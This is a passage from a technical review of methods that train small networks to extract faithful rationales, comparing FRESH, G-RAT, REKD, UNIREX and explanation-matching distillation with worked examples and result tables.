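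| Findings of clinical trials, 10% | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment of film reviews, 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Reading comprehension, 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

FRESH with attention did much better than the 2016 method on three tasks and about as well on the other two. Its scores also varied less between runs. Over five runs on the film-review sentences, FRESH scored between 0.80 and 0.82, while the 2016 method scored between 0.47 and 0.84. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the 2016 method. It tended to select everything or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut its rationales to the target length after training.

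Training a separate extractor on the marks did not improve the results. The extractor's main benefit is that it can also learn from human marks, but doing so helped a little on the clinical trials and not at all on reading comprehension.

Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify 100 film reviews from the extracts alone. The majority vote of three readers was right for 92% of FRESH's unbroken passages and 84% of random passages of the same length, so even a random passage covering 30% of a film review usually reveals the verdict. With scattered words, the majority was right for 87% of FRESH's selections and 65% of random ones.

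### Faithful to the new predictor

FRESH guarantees that the new predictor used only the extract. Jain and colleagues state that the scores need not identify the words that informed the first classifier, because they use the scores only to find useful extracts. That is reasonable if the new predictor will replace the first classifier. But the guarantee doesn't show which words the first classifier relied on, so it is not enough for auditing that classifier.

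The teacher's output depends only on "excellent", but suppose its attention weights are higher for "five stars" wherever that phrase appears. FRESH then extracts "five stars" from the 480 reviews that contain both cues. For simplicity, assume the new predictor trains on the teacher's classes. It learns to output "positive" for either cue and agrees with the teacher on 980 of the 1,000 reviews, all but the 20 that contain "five stars" alone. Yet for 480 of the teacher's 500 positive predictions, the rationale is a phrase that had no effect on the teacher's output.

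Jain and colleagues point out that attention weights can mislead in this way because they apply to internal vectors that mix information from many words. A high weight at one position may reflect words elsewhere in the text.

The new predictor was more accurate with attention scores on the film-review sentences and with gradient scores on reading comprehension. This shows which extracts contain more information about the label, but not which scores are closer to the first classifier's reasoning.

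FRESH removes one cause of label encoding. The extractor gets no feedback from the new predictor, so training does not reward it for choosing words as a code for the label. A dominant selector is still possible, because the first classifier reads the whole text and may give high scores to words that match a label it predicted from other evidence.

### G-RAT

FRESH trains its networks one after another. G-RAT, the method in *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability* (Hu and Yu, 2024), instead trains a selector and predictor together with a third network, the guidance module, which takes the full text as input. G-RAT uses the guidance module's word weights to train the selector and its class probabilities to train the predictor.

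The guidance module computes a vector $\hat H_t$ for each word and a weight for each vector:

$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(\hat H W_1 + \epsilon), \qquad H = (\alpha \odot \hat H)\,W_2$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the module predicts the class from $H$. Unlike the attention weights in FRESH, these weights directly scale what the module uses for its prediction, so a weight of zero removes the vector at that position. However, the recurrent network that produces the vectors may already have copied information about that word into neighbouring vectors.

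The weights add up to 1, so in a long text even an important word has a small weight. To turn the weights into targets, Hu and Yu divide each one by the average and cap the result at 1. If five words have weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the average is 0.20 and the targets are 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Every word of at least average weight gets the full target, so the usual penalties are still needed to keep the rationale short.

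The noise is meant to disrupt label encoding. A noise value of one standard deviation multiplies or divides a word's weight by 2.7 before normalisation, so the targets keep changing during training. This makes it hard for a selector that follows them to maintain a code that depends on exact positions. Hu and Yu add the noise to the targets because adding it to the mask might make training unstable.

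The second signal is an output-matching loss, which uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence as A2R does. Training shifts gradually from the word weights to the outputs:

$$L_{\text{g\&m}} = \tau\,\lambda_{\text{guide}} L_{\text{guide}} + (1-\tau)\,\lambda_{\text{match}} L_{\text{match}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a coefficient that falls steadily from 1 to 0, and $L_{\text{guide}}$ is the cross-entropy between the selector's output and the targets. Hu and Yu reduce the first term so that the selector doesn't become too dependent on the weights. They increase the second because the module's predictions are of little use until it has learned the task.

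The G-RAT paper tested its method on selectors first trained to signal the class by keeping or dropping the first token of a beer review. Joint training began once the signal reached a chosen accuracy. G-RAT's guidance module started from the same misleading parameters as the selector. The table shows F1 scores against the words people marked for the standard method, FR (whose selector and predictor share an encoder) and G-RAT.

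| Accuracy of the initial signal | Aspect | Standard method | FR | G-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 55% | Aroma | 61.6 | 69.3 | 74.7 |
| | Palate | 0.2 | 26.5 | 62.1 |
| About 70% | Aroma | 43.1 | 38.5 | 71.9 |
| | Palate | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50.4 |
| About 75% | Aroma | 1.9 | 1.8 | 58.5 |
| | Palate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The guidance helps a great deal until the initial signal gets too strong, then fails suddenly. With a signal of about 80%, G-RAT's F1 was 5.8 for aroma and 0.2 for palate, although its accuracy was still 85% and 87%. In a similar test with an initial signal of 75.5%, DAR had an F1 of 49.7 on palate. Hu and Yu's test may be harder because they kept the penalties for length and scatter while training the misleading selector, so the two results don't show which method is more robust.

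In ordinary training, G-RAT had the highest F1 on five of six aspects of beer and hotel reviews, usually by a small margin. Removing the word weights lowered F1 by 2.6 to 11.3 points, while removing output matching instead lowered it by 0.8 to 7.4 points. The word weights contributed more on every aspect except appearance, where the two losses were almost equal.

G-RAT's guidance module learns from the true labels alongside the student, and Hu and Yu discard it after training, so it is not a reference classifier. They measure overlap with human annotations, not whether the weights or the rationales reflect the module's predictions. A frozen teacher with a similar attention layer could replace the module, and the rest of the method would still work because the student's losses do not change the module's parameters. The noise would then affect the training targets but not the teacher's actual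 predictions.

### Selecting the words a network can use

A different kind of signal about which words matter comes from the network's internal response to its input. The standard objective, maximum mutual information (MMI), in practice means minimising the prediction error on the true label. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, start from the weakness that once a rationale contains part of the evidence, adding the rest barely reduces this error.

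Suppose "superb" and "smiling" each add 3 to the predictor's log-odds for "positive", which start at 0. The first word raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.953 and lowers the loss by 0.64. The second raises it to 0.998 but lowers the loss by only 0.05, so training does little to make the selector pick it. Liu and colleagues give this as one cause of the problem. The other is that two pieces of evidence often carry overlapping information about the label, though they acknowledge that sometimes two words are informative only together.

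Matching a confident teacher's output has the same weakness. Suppose the teacher gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the student reaches the same probability from "superb" alone, the loss is zero, even if the teacher also used "smiling".

Liu and colleagues replace the selector's objective with the length of an internal vector. The predictor consists of an encoder, $\mathrm{Enc}$, which turns the rationale into a vector, and a final layer that turns the vector into class probabilities. The selector minimises

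$$L_{\text{norm}} = -\log \big\|\mathrm{Enc}(m \odot x)\big\|_2$$

while the predictor still learns from the true labels. The two networks take turns. Because the selector's updates leave the encoder fixed, the encoder can't lower this loss by simply enlarging its output.

The reasoning comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A trained network's weight matrices tend to respond to only some directions in their input. For instance, the matrix that maps $(a, b)$ to $(a, 0)$ keeps the length of (3, 0) at 3 but turns (0, 3) into zero. If training has aligned the responsive directions with useful features, a long output vector suggests that the network can use the input.

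As a check, Liu and colleagues took the words people had marked in beer reviews, replaced some with random words from the same review, and ran the result through a trained predictor. Once marked words made up more than about 60% of the input, accuracy and prediction loss improved only slowly. The vector's length grew faster as the proportion increased.

The gradient shows what kind of word the new objective favours. With $e$ for the encoder's output,

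$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{norm}}}{\partial m_t} = -\frac{1}{\|e\|^2}\; e \cdot \frac{\partial e}{\partial m_t}$$

so a word gains if it pushes the vector further in the direction it already points. Suppose the contributions of words simply add up, and "superb" alone gives (3, 0). If "smiling" contributes (1, 0), the length rises to 4, and the selector has a clear reason to add it. The effect of "drags" depends on how the encoder represents criticism. A contribution of (−2, 0) would shorten the vector to 1, and the selector would drop the word. A contribution of (0, 2) would lengthen it to 3.6, and the selector would keep it. The objective may therefore favour or discourage evidence against the prediction.

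The table shows F1 against human marks for networks without pretraining.

| Dataset | Label loss | Vector length | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotels, service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotels, cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The two objectives seem to complement each other. Early in training, when the rationale contains few useful words, the label loss provides the stronger signal, and later the vector's length does. The gains over the standard method were larger with BERT, where scores rose from 25.2 to 49.9 for appearance and from 32.0 to 57.6 for aroma, though Liu and colleagues took the baseline scores from another paper.

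This objective addresses what a network uses more directly than the label loss does, but the network here is the student's own predictor, and the aim is again to explain the labels, not a specific model. Replacing $\mathrm{Enc}$ with a frozen teacher's encoder would make this a probe of that teacher. Liu and colleagues did not test this, although they suggest that the method could one day be used to examine pretrained encoders.

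A long vector would still be weak evidence of grounding because, as with activation matching, much of it may not affect the output. The teacher would also once again have to process fragments, so the advantage of analysing only whole texts would be lost.

### REKD

Dai and Goebel's REKD (rationale extraction with knowledge distillation) trains a small student with the help of a larger rationale model. They presented it at ICML in 2026.

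Learning to select words and predict from them at the same time is especially hard for small networks. Dai and Goebel trained vision transformers of three sizes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The transformers divide each image into 196 patches, and restricting the predictor to about 15% of them lowered accuracy by 2.0 points for the largest network, 9.2 for the middle one and 17.1 for the smallest.

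For each word or patch $t$, let $s_t$ be the pair of softened probabilities for dropping and keeping it, computed with the Gumbel-Softmax formula. Let $q$ be the class probabilities, softened by the same temperature $\tau$. With superscripts $T$ for the teacher and $S$ for the student, the loss is

$$L_{\text{REKD}} = \alpha L_{\text{RE}} + (1-\alpha)\Big[\lambda_R \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(s_t^{T}\,\|\,s_t^{S}\big) + \tau^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q^{T}\,\|\,q^{S}\big)\Big]$$

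where $L_{\text{RE}}$ is the student's ordinary loss, made up of its error on the true label and a penalty for missing the target length. The experiments used $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\lambda_R = 0.5$.

Suppose the student keeps both "superb" and "drags" with a softened probability of 0.6, while the teacher's values are 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.23 for "superb" and 0.55 for "drags". Training therefore raises the student's probability for "superb" and, more strongly, lowers it for "drags".

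The temperature follows a fixed schedule over $K$ training steps:

$$\tau_k = \tau_0\, e^{-\gamma k}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{\tau_0}{\tau_K}$$

The temperature starts at 5, reaches 0.71 halfway through and ends at 0.1. If the teacher's log-odds for keeping a word are 2 and the noise terms cancel, the softened probability is 0.60 at the start, 0.94 halfway and almost 1 at the end. The student therefore learns the teacher's approximate selections before its definite ones.

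The factor $\tau^2$ comes from standard distillation, where it compensates for the smaller gradients that a high temperature causes. Dai and Goebel leave it out of the selection term because it would make that term's gradient disappear as the temperature fell. The gradient of the prediction term does shrink in this way. With respect to the student's class scores, it is $\tau(q^S - q^T)$, which can't exceed 0.1 in size at the final temperature, so the teacher's predictions have little influence by the end of training, though its selections still matter.

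The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. Rationales covered about 10% of the tokens in IMDB reviews and 15% of the patches in images. For CIFAR-100, Dai and Goebel used the dataset's 20 broad classes instead of its 100 narrow ones.

| Task | Network | Whole input | Rationale, no teacher | Rationale, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT Base (teacher) | 91.4 | 91.2 | |
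| | BERT Small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| | BERT Mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT Base (teacher) | 98.4 | 96.4 | |
| | ViT Small | 98.1 | 88.9 | 96.8 |
| | ViT Tiny | 96.8 | 79.7 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT Base (teacher) | 94.7 | 83.0 | |
| | ViT Small | 94.4 | 77.9 | 84.5 |
| | ViT Tiny | 90.3 | 64.5 | 77.7 |

Every student improved. On the image tasks, ViT Small beat the average ViT Base rationale model but not the teachers it learned from, which were better than average, at 96.9% and 84.8%.

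The IMDB students also beat classifiers of the same size that read the whole review. Dai and Goebel suggest that the teacher's rationales contain patterns those classifiers missed. Learning from the larger BERT Base could also explain the result, so a fairer comparison would be with a small full-text classifier that had learned from it too.

Further tests on CIFAR-10 separated the parts of the method:

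| Training signal | ViT Small | ViT Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 88.9 | 79.7 |
| Teacher's predictions, with the student's own loss | 70.2 | 65.0 |
| Teacher's selections, with the student's own loss | 96.7 | 93.0 |
| Selections and predictions, with the student's own loss | 96.8 | 93.6 |
| Selections and predictions only | 96.7 | 92.8 |
| A teacher of the student's own size, with the student's own loss | 91.1 | 82.0 |

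Almost all of the benefit came from the selections. Adding only the teacher's predictions made the students 15 to 19 points worse than having no teacher, so output matching does not always help the selector. One possible reason is that the student's predictor had to reproduce probabilities based on patches that its own selector had not found. The last row shows that the extra supervision helps somewhat even without a stronger teacher.

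### When the teacher is itself a rationale model

In FRESH, an attribution method has to estimate which words the classifier used. In REKD, those words are known exactly, because the teacher's predictor receives only the words the teacher selected. If the student keeps the same words, its rationale is grounded without attribution error, since it is the same input the predictor used to compute the class.

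But such a rationale is grounded in the teacher's select-and-predict system, not in a classifier that reads the whole text. To ground it in such a classifier, one would first have to train the large rationale model to explain the classifier, perhaps with the frozen-teacher loss described earlier, and then distil that model into the small one. Each step can lose evidence. If the large model's rationales contain 80% of the words the classifier relies on, and the small model finds 80% of those, only 64% of the classifier's evidence remains.

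The teacher's selector may also have learned to send covert signals to its predictor, which the selection term would pass on to the student. Dai and Goebel acknowledge that selectors and predictors can develop such signals, but argue that following a validated teacher stops the student from inventing its own. This seems right, but the protection depends on how well the teacher was validated, and the experiments measured only accuracy at a given rationale length. A simple check would be to give the teacher's rationales to a separate full-text classifier, as in Holvoet's test.

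Dai and Goebel chose accuracy on principle; on their conference poster, they reject the idea that machine rationales should match human ones. Their paper gives the example of a model that predicts cancer from a hospital's name, which is a poor medical reason but a correct explanation of the model. This is a good argument against using human marks to judge faithfulness, but it doesn't make accuracy a good replacement, since label encoding can produce high accuracy too.

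Even within REKD's own system, the results do not show how well the student represents the teacher. Dai and Goebel do not report how often the two predict the same class or how many of the same words they select. On CIFAR-10, the ViT Small student's accuracy was within a tenth of a point of its teacher's. Both were right on about 97% of images, so they must have predicted the same class on at least 93%, but they could still have selected different patches.

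### Learning from a few human marks

*Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization* (Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee, 2021) uses a teacher's word choices to make up for a shortage of labelled data. The teacher, a BERT model, learns from 100 texts per class, each with a true label and human-marked words. It then predicts the class and the important words for many unlabelled texts, and a student of the same design learns from these predictions. The student becomes the next teacher, trains again on the labelled texts, and the cycle repeats.

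The student gives more weight to the teacher's more confident predictions. It also has to predict the teacher's class from the selected words alone, and to be as uncertain as possible without them. Without the uncertainty requirement or a penalty on length, the model tended to select the whole text.

Across five datasets, self-training raised the average F1 for class predictions from 62 to 66, compared with 79 for a model trained on all the labels and human-marked words. Overlap with those words improved on four datasets but fell from 30 to 19 on the clinical trials dataset.

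The training signal for words here starts from human annotations, so it trains the selector for plausibility. The final model can also read the full text when it predicts the class, so it isn't guaranteed to rely on the words it selects. The study adds a measured case of errors passing from teacher to student. On most datasets, the selected words began to drift after about ten rounds, which Bhat and colleagues attribute to mistakes in the teacher's guesses. They recommend stopping early, based on the rationale loss on held-out texts.

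### What each signal costs and which errors it passes on

| Method | Source of the word signal | Main extra cost | Error the student can inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRESH | Attention or gradients of a full-text classifier | Training and running another classifier | High scores for words that do not affect the classifier |
| G-RAT | Weights in a network that learns alongside the student | A third network during training | Misleading weights, especially early in training |
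| Vector length | Response of the predictor's encoder | Separate updates for selector and predictor | Words to which the encoder responds but the output does not |
| REKD | Selections of a larger rationale model | Training the larger model | The larger model's poor selections or codes |
| Self-training | Human marks and the teacher's guesses | A few hundred marked texts and repeated training | Wrong guesses, which can build up over the rounds |

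Random errors in the targets are less harmful than systematic ones because they can average out during training. Suppose an attribution method overlooks "superb" in a random 30% of the reviews where the teacher used it. A selector that can't predict which reviews these are will learn to give the word a probability of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps the word every time, so its rationales are better than the targets it learned from. But if the method always gives full stops a high score, the selector learns to keep full stops, and more training data only makes it more confident in doing so.

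Attribution methods probably make many systematic errors. The methods that Pruthi and colleagues compared usually shared less than a third of their top words, so at least some of them must regularly miss words the classifier used or include words it did not. None of the studies in the table measured how much of this error was passed on to the student.

Measuring the teacher's response directly would avoid some errors but take more computation. For the teacher that uses only "excellent", deleting that word changes the log-odds by 4, while deleting "five stars" changes them by 0, so the targets would be correct. Deleting one token at a time from IMDB's 20,000 training reviews, each 256 tokens long, takes about 5.1 million runs of the teacher, compared with 20,000 for attention scores. The extra runs are needed only once, because the trained selector needs a single pass for each new text.

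Single deletions still fail when the evidence is redundant. For the teacher that accepts either cue, both cues would get a target of 0. Testing every pair of tokens would reveal the problem but takes 32,640 runs per review. Deletion also gives the teacher unfamiliar inputs, which this approach was meant to avoid, although a review with one word missing is much closer to the training data than a rationale of five words surrounded by blanks.

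A safeguard that takes less work is to measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness on the teacher for a few hundred texts, first using the words that the attribution method marked and then using the words that the trained selector keeps. Poor scores in the first check indicate a problem with the attribution method. If the scores are good in the first check but poor in the second, the selector has failed to learn the targets.

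## When grounding, faithfulness and accuracy conflict

Even a selector that perfectly identifies the evidence its teacher uses can produce rationales that look bad. If the teacher is wrong, the rationale will support the wrong class. If the teacher's decision depends on forty words, a five-word rationale will not be enough to reproduce it. How much either problem matters depends on whether the student is meant to explain the teacher or replace it.

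### A teacher that takes a shortcut

Suppose a teacher was trained on film reviews from several websites. One site prints "read more" under every review, and most of its reviewers are harsh, so the teacher classifies every review with that phrase as negative. In a test set of 1,000 reviews, 200 contain the phrase, and 150 of those are actually negative. The table compares the teacher with a student that was trained on a cleaner set of labelled reviews and ignores the phrase.

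| | Teacher | Student trained on clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 200 reviews with "read more" | 150 | 190 |
| Correct on the other 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 95% |

A student that made the same predictions as the teacher, for the same reasons, would also be 91% accurate. Its rationale for all 200 reviews would be "read more", which no reader would mark as a reason to call a film bad. This student would do worse on both accuracy and plausibility than the student trained on clean labels.

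For an auditor, though, "read more" is the right rationale, both for the teacher's correct predictions and for its errors. The phrase decided 200 predictions, and a list of errors would contain only 50 of them. The student trained on clean labels would explain the other 150 with words such as "dull" and "wooden", and the auditor might conclude that the teacher bases its predictions on sensible evidence.

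Deleting the phrase and rerunning the teacher would reveal only part of the problem. If the teacher is 95% accurate without the phrase, about 55 of the 200 predictions would change, because most of the negative reviews also contain ordinary criticism. Adding the phrase to positive reviews from other sites is a stronger test, because the teacher would classify all of them as negative.

A student that will replace the teacher should not learn this habit, which could cause more errors if the site hired kinder reviewers. Correcting the teacher first or training on reliable labels would help. DAR's loss, which targets the true class, would also push the selector away from "read more" in the 50 reviews where the phrase is misleading.

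### Evidence spread over many words

Suppose the teacher counts favourable words. Its log-odds for "positive" start at −4 and rise by 0.4 with each favourable word. Half the reviews have 15 such words, which gives a probability of 0.88, and the other half have 5, which gives 0.12. The rationale can contain at most five words.

If the selector always picks favourable words, the rationale for every review is five favourable words. The predictor can't distinguish the two kinds of review, so its best output is 0.50 and it agrees with the teacher half the time. With a limit of six words, the student could distinguish them, because only the reviews with 15 favourable words can supply six. The frozen teacher would need 11 favourable words to predict "positive", and all 15 to reach 0.88.

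Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, prove a general result of this kind for true labels. An ideal predictor that uses only some of the relevant features can't have a lower expected error than one that uses all of them. Its error is strictly higher if the missing features carry further information about the label. The argument also works with the teacher's output as the target. If $x_S$ is the part of the input that the predictor receives, the lowest possible squared error is

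$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\big[(h(x) - f(x_S))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(h(x) \mid x_S)\big]$$

In the example, the teacher's output is 0.38 above or below 0.50, so the error is at least 0.38², or about 0.144. Only a longer rationale can lower this minimum.

The proof assumes that $x_S$ contains the same features for every input, but a selector can choose different words for each text. It could keep five favourable words when the teacher predicts "positive" and five neutral ones when it predicts "negative". Agreement would then reach 100% without longer rationales, but only because a dominant selector had already counted the evidence in the full text. High agreement from very short rationales is therefore suspicious if the teacher's evidence is known to be diffuse.

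An average over several lengths can hide this conflict. Chan and colleagues average sufficiency and comprehensiveness over rationales covering 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, so good results at 50% can offset poor ones at 5%. Plotting each score against length would be more informative. In an audit, it also makes sense to let the length vary, adding words until the teacher's output is close enough to its output for the full text. If that takes half the text, the evidence is diffuse, which a fixed limit of five words would hide.

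### Whether matching predictions transfers reasoning

The invented review with two cues showed that a student can match a teacher's predictions using different evidence. An experiment with photographs of birds found the same problem in trained networks. At a computer vision conference in 2024, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, in *Good Teachers Explain*, compared ordinary distillation with a version that also matches the teacher's explanations. Their students read whole images, so there is no selector and no rationale. The loss is

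$$L = \tau^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(h(x)\,\|\,f(x)\big) + \lambda\,\big[1 - \cos\big(E_h(x),\, E_f(x)\big)\big]$$

where both networks' outputs are softened with temperature $\tau$. $E_h(x)$ and $E_f(x)$ are heat maps that show which parts of the image supported the teacher's predicted class in each network. The cosine is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern. For standard networks, the maps come from Grad-CAM, an attribution method that combines a layer's activations with their gradients.

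The task was to tell water birds from land birds. In the training images, water birds appeared over water and land birds over land, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. The teacher had special training to make it use the bird. The test images showed water birds on land and land birds on water. The table gives percentages for a ResNet-18 student (a fairly small image network) learning from a larger ResNet-50 teacher.

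| Test backgrounds and training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with explanations | Agreement, ordinary | Agreement, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 700 epochs | 95.5 | 97.4 | 95.5 | 97.6 |
| Swapped, 700 epochs | 31.1 | 36.8 | 61.8 | 69.1 |
| Swapped, with blended training images | 29.4 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 74.6 |
| Swapped, longer training | 37.9 | 47.7 | 69.2 | 80.2 |

After ordinary distillation, the student agreed with the teacher on 95.5% of familiar images but only 61.8% of those with swapped backgrounds. Its accuracy on the swapped images was 31.1%, worse than guessing, which suggests that it often relied on the background. Training the student to match the teacher's predictions therefore did not reliably teach it to use the bird as the teacher did, and a test on familiar images would barely have revealed this.

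Matching explanations helped in every setting. It also helped four other types of student network, raising their accuracy on images with swapped backgrounds by 10 to 14 points and their agreement with the teacher by 9 to 12 points. But the best agreement in the table is still only 80.2%, and some of it consists of shared errors. Given the bound that links agreement and accuracy, the teacher can't have been right on more than about 68% of the swapped images, so training it to use the bird only partly worked.

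Matching the networks' internal features can also help. ReviewKD, an earlier method that does this, reached 49.3% accuracy and 79.5% agreement after longer training, about the same as explanation matching. Longer training also helped ordinary distillation. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues take this as further evidence that matching outputs may be enough if training lasts long enough, but their own results were still far from full agreement.

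The amount and variety of data also matter. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, students trained on 50 images per class gained 5.1 points of accuracy and 6.2 points of agreement from matching the teacher's explanations. With the full training set, accuracy was 71.8% with or without explanation matching, and agreement rose only from 81.2% to 81.6%. This suggests that a large and varied set of predictions contains most of what a student needs to agree with the teacher on ordinary images. The agreement doesn't show that the two networks use the same evidence, because ImageNet's test images don't separate cues that usually occur together.

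In another test, one teacher kept its heat map inside the boxes that people had drawn around objects, while another tried to fill the boxes. On a measure of how much of the map falls inside the boxes, the first teacher scored 75.7 and the second scored 65.0. Their ordinary students scored 60.1 and 58.9, so they had learned little of the difference. Students trained with explanation matching scored 71.1 and 60.3. The loss trains students to match their teacher's maps, so these scores are weak evidence of shared reasoning, but the F1 for class predictions also rose, from 60.1 to 67.6 for the first teacher's student.

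The bird experiment favours explanation matching because the teacher had learned to use the right feature. The loss doesn't distinguish good features from shortcuts. A teacher that relied on the background would presumably pass that reliance on to its students, which would do worse on swapped images as they became better grounded. The study doesn't test such a teacher.

### Poor explanations as training targets

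If the target explanations are poor, matching them can lower accuracy. Hong and colleagues show this with ALIGN, which trains an image classifier together with a second network, the masker. The masker is trained to find a small, smooth region that makes the true class likely when the classifier is given only that region, and unlikely when it is given only the rest. The classifier learns from the true labels and from an extra loss that brings its Grad-CAM map closer to the mask. Training alternates between the two networks, so each adapts to the other.

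To test the choice of target, they replaced the learned masks with masks from SAM, a general segmentation model that outlines objects without information about the classification task. They also tried using each pixel's brightness as the mask. The table shows accuracy in percent on four sets of photographs.

| Target for the classifier's heat map | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
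| None | 85.61 | 80.31 | 99.95 | 81.76 |
| SAM's masks | 85.51 | 77.66 | 99.80 | 79.70 |
| Pixel brightness | 86.90 | 78.79 | 99.86 | 80.13 |
| ALIGN's learned masks | 86.91 | 80.23 | 99.98 | 82.54 |

Using SAM's masks as the target gave lower accuracy than using no target on all four datasets. Hong and colleagues describe both SAM's masks and pixel brightness as improvements over no target, but in the table, accuracy improves only with brightness on VOC2007. The results fit better with their main argument, that poor supervision can do harm. Without figures for the spread between runs, only the losses of 2.7 points on LabelMe and 2.1 points on SUN09 are large enough to take seriously. Pixel brightness did better than SAM on every dataset, even though it contains no information about object location.

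SAM's masks also seem to leave out things that classifiers use. When the researchers blurred everything outside the masks at test time, an ordinary classifier was 80.0% accurate on VOC2007 with SAM's masks and 85.9% with the learned ones. The test used finished classifiers and did not compare training targets, but it may help explain why SAM's masks were poor targets.

The benefit of good masks was smaller than the harm from bad ones. Compared with using no target, ALIGN's largest gain was 1.3 points, and on LabelMe it was very slightly worse. Results on unfamiliar data were mixed. When a classifier trained on one of the four sets was tested on another, ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in 8 of 12 combinations. On Terra Incognita, which has wildlife photographs from four locations, it was the most accurate in only 1 of 12.

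None of these targets comes from a teacher classifier, so the experiment is about the reduction in accuracy, not about grounding. If the student will replace the teacher, its developers can compare accuracy with and without the explanation loss and remove the loss if it hurts. If the student is used to audit the teacher, accuracy doesn't show whether the loss is doing harm. Poor attributions might even improve accuracy, for instance by omitting "read more" from the targets when the teacher relies on it.

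### Changing the classifier to fit its explanation

Chan and colleagues designed their joint training method, UNIREX, to satisfy several standards at once. Its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha_c L_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s L_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the true label from the full text, and $L_{\text{plaus}}$ measures how far the extractor's word scores are from the words people marked. With $R$ for the rationale and $\ell$ for the classifier's error on the true label, the comprehensiveness loss is

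$$L_{\text{comp}} = \max\big(-\mu,\ \ell(x) - \ell(x \setminus R)\big) + \mu$$

With a margin $\mu$ of 1, for example, the loss is 0 if removing the rationale raises the error from 0.1 to 1.1, and 1 if removing it makes no difference. The sufficiency loss works the same way but is lower when the error on the rationale alone is low.

The extractor picks the highest-scoring words, and gradients can't pass through that choice. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency losses therefore train the classifier, which learns to depend on the chosen words. The extractor learns mainly from human annotations, although in one version the two networks share an encoder that learns from every loss. When the teacher is frozen, the explanation is changed to fit the classifier instead.

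The table shows results on SST, a set of film-review sentences. The first two rows are for an ordinary classifier explained with integrated gradients, an attribution method that sums gradients over a number of steps. The next three are for classifiers trained to fit fixed word scores.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, 3 steps | 93.8 | 0.119 | 0.258 |
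| Ordinary classifier, 50 steps | 93.8 | 0.265 | 0.199 |
| Trained to fit random scores | 94.1 | 0.171 | 0.327 |
| Trained to fit human marks | 93.8 | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| Trained to fit the reverse of human marks | 93.5 | 0.242 | 0.357 |
| UNIREX with a shared encoder | 93.7 | 0.302 | 0.113 |

UNIREX did best on both faithfulness measures and lost almost no accuracy. Its lead is smaller than it appears in the main comparison, however, because that comparison uses integrated gradients with only 3 steps to save computation. Using the usual 50 steps more than doubles the comprehensiveness score of integrated gradients.

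The classifier trained to fit random scores had higher comprehensiveness than the 3-step baseline but worse sufficiency. Comprehensiveness was also about the same for human marks and their reverse. A good score on one of these measures therefore doesn't show that the rationale contains sensible evidence or that it describes how the classifier would have worked without the extra training.

To compare systems overall, Chan and colleagues rescale every measure so that the worst system scores 0 and the best scores 1:

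$$\frac{z - z_{\min}}{z_{\max} - z_{\min}}$$

The UNIREX paper reverses the scale for measures where low values are good, averages the results within faithfulness, plausibility and task performance, and then averages those three numbers. Across five datasets, the best version of UNIREX beat the strongest baselines by an average of 32.9% on this combined score.

A system can get a high combined score even if its explanations are unfaithful. One version of UNIREX, trained only for accuracy and plausibility, had the worst faithfulness of all the systems that learned from human marks, yet its combined score was well above every baseline's. The versions with the highest combined scores were only moderately faithful compared with the other systems. FRESH and A2R, when also trained on human marks, were more faithful but less accurate.

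The rescaling also makes the result depend on which systems are compared. Suppose system A has a comprehensiveness of 0.30 and an accuracy of 93%, while B has 0.20 and 94%. If these are the only two systems and measures, A's rescaled scores are 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for accuracy, B's are the reverse, and they tie. Now add system C, with a comprehensiveness of 0.25 and an accuracy of 74%. A's rescaled accuracy rises from 0 to 0.95, so A beats B easily, although neither system has changed. Reporting the original measures separately avoids both problems.

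A small user study by the same team shows how plausible rationales can mislead readers. Five people saw 50 SST sentences with highlighted words and guessed which class each model had predicted. They were right 83.6% of the time for a version of UNIREX, but only 41.2% for A2R trained with human highlights. A2R's highlights closely resembled the human ones, which support the true label, but its predictions were often wrong. Readers were still more confident with A2R's highlights than with those of any other trained system. Their answers did not agree closely, so small differences between systems mean little, but A2R's below-chance result is hard to dismiss.

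### One network for the class and the words

A more basic objection is that using a separate teacher creates the conflict. If a single network makes the prediction and scores the words, there is no student to disagree with it. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025; first published in 2024) presents such a network, which reads the whole text and outputs class probabilities and a separate mask for each class.

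Training has three steps:

1. The network classifies the full text and learns from the true label in the usual way.
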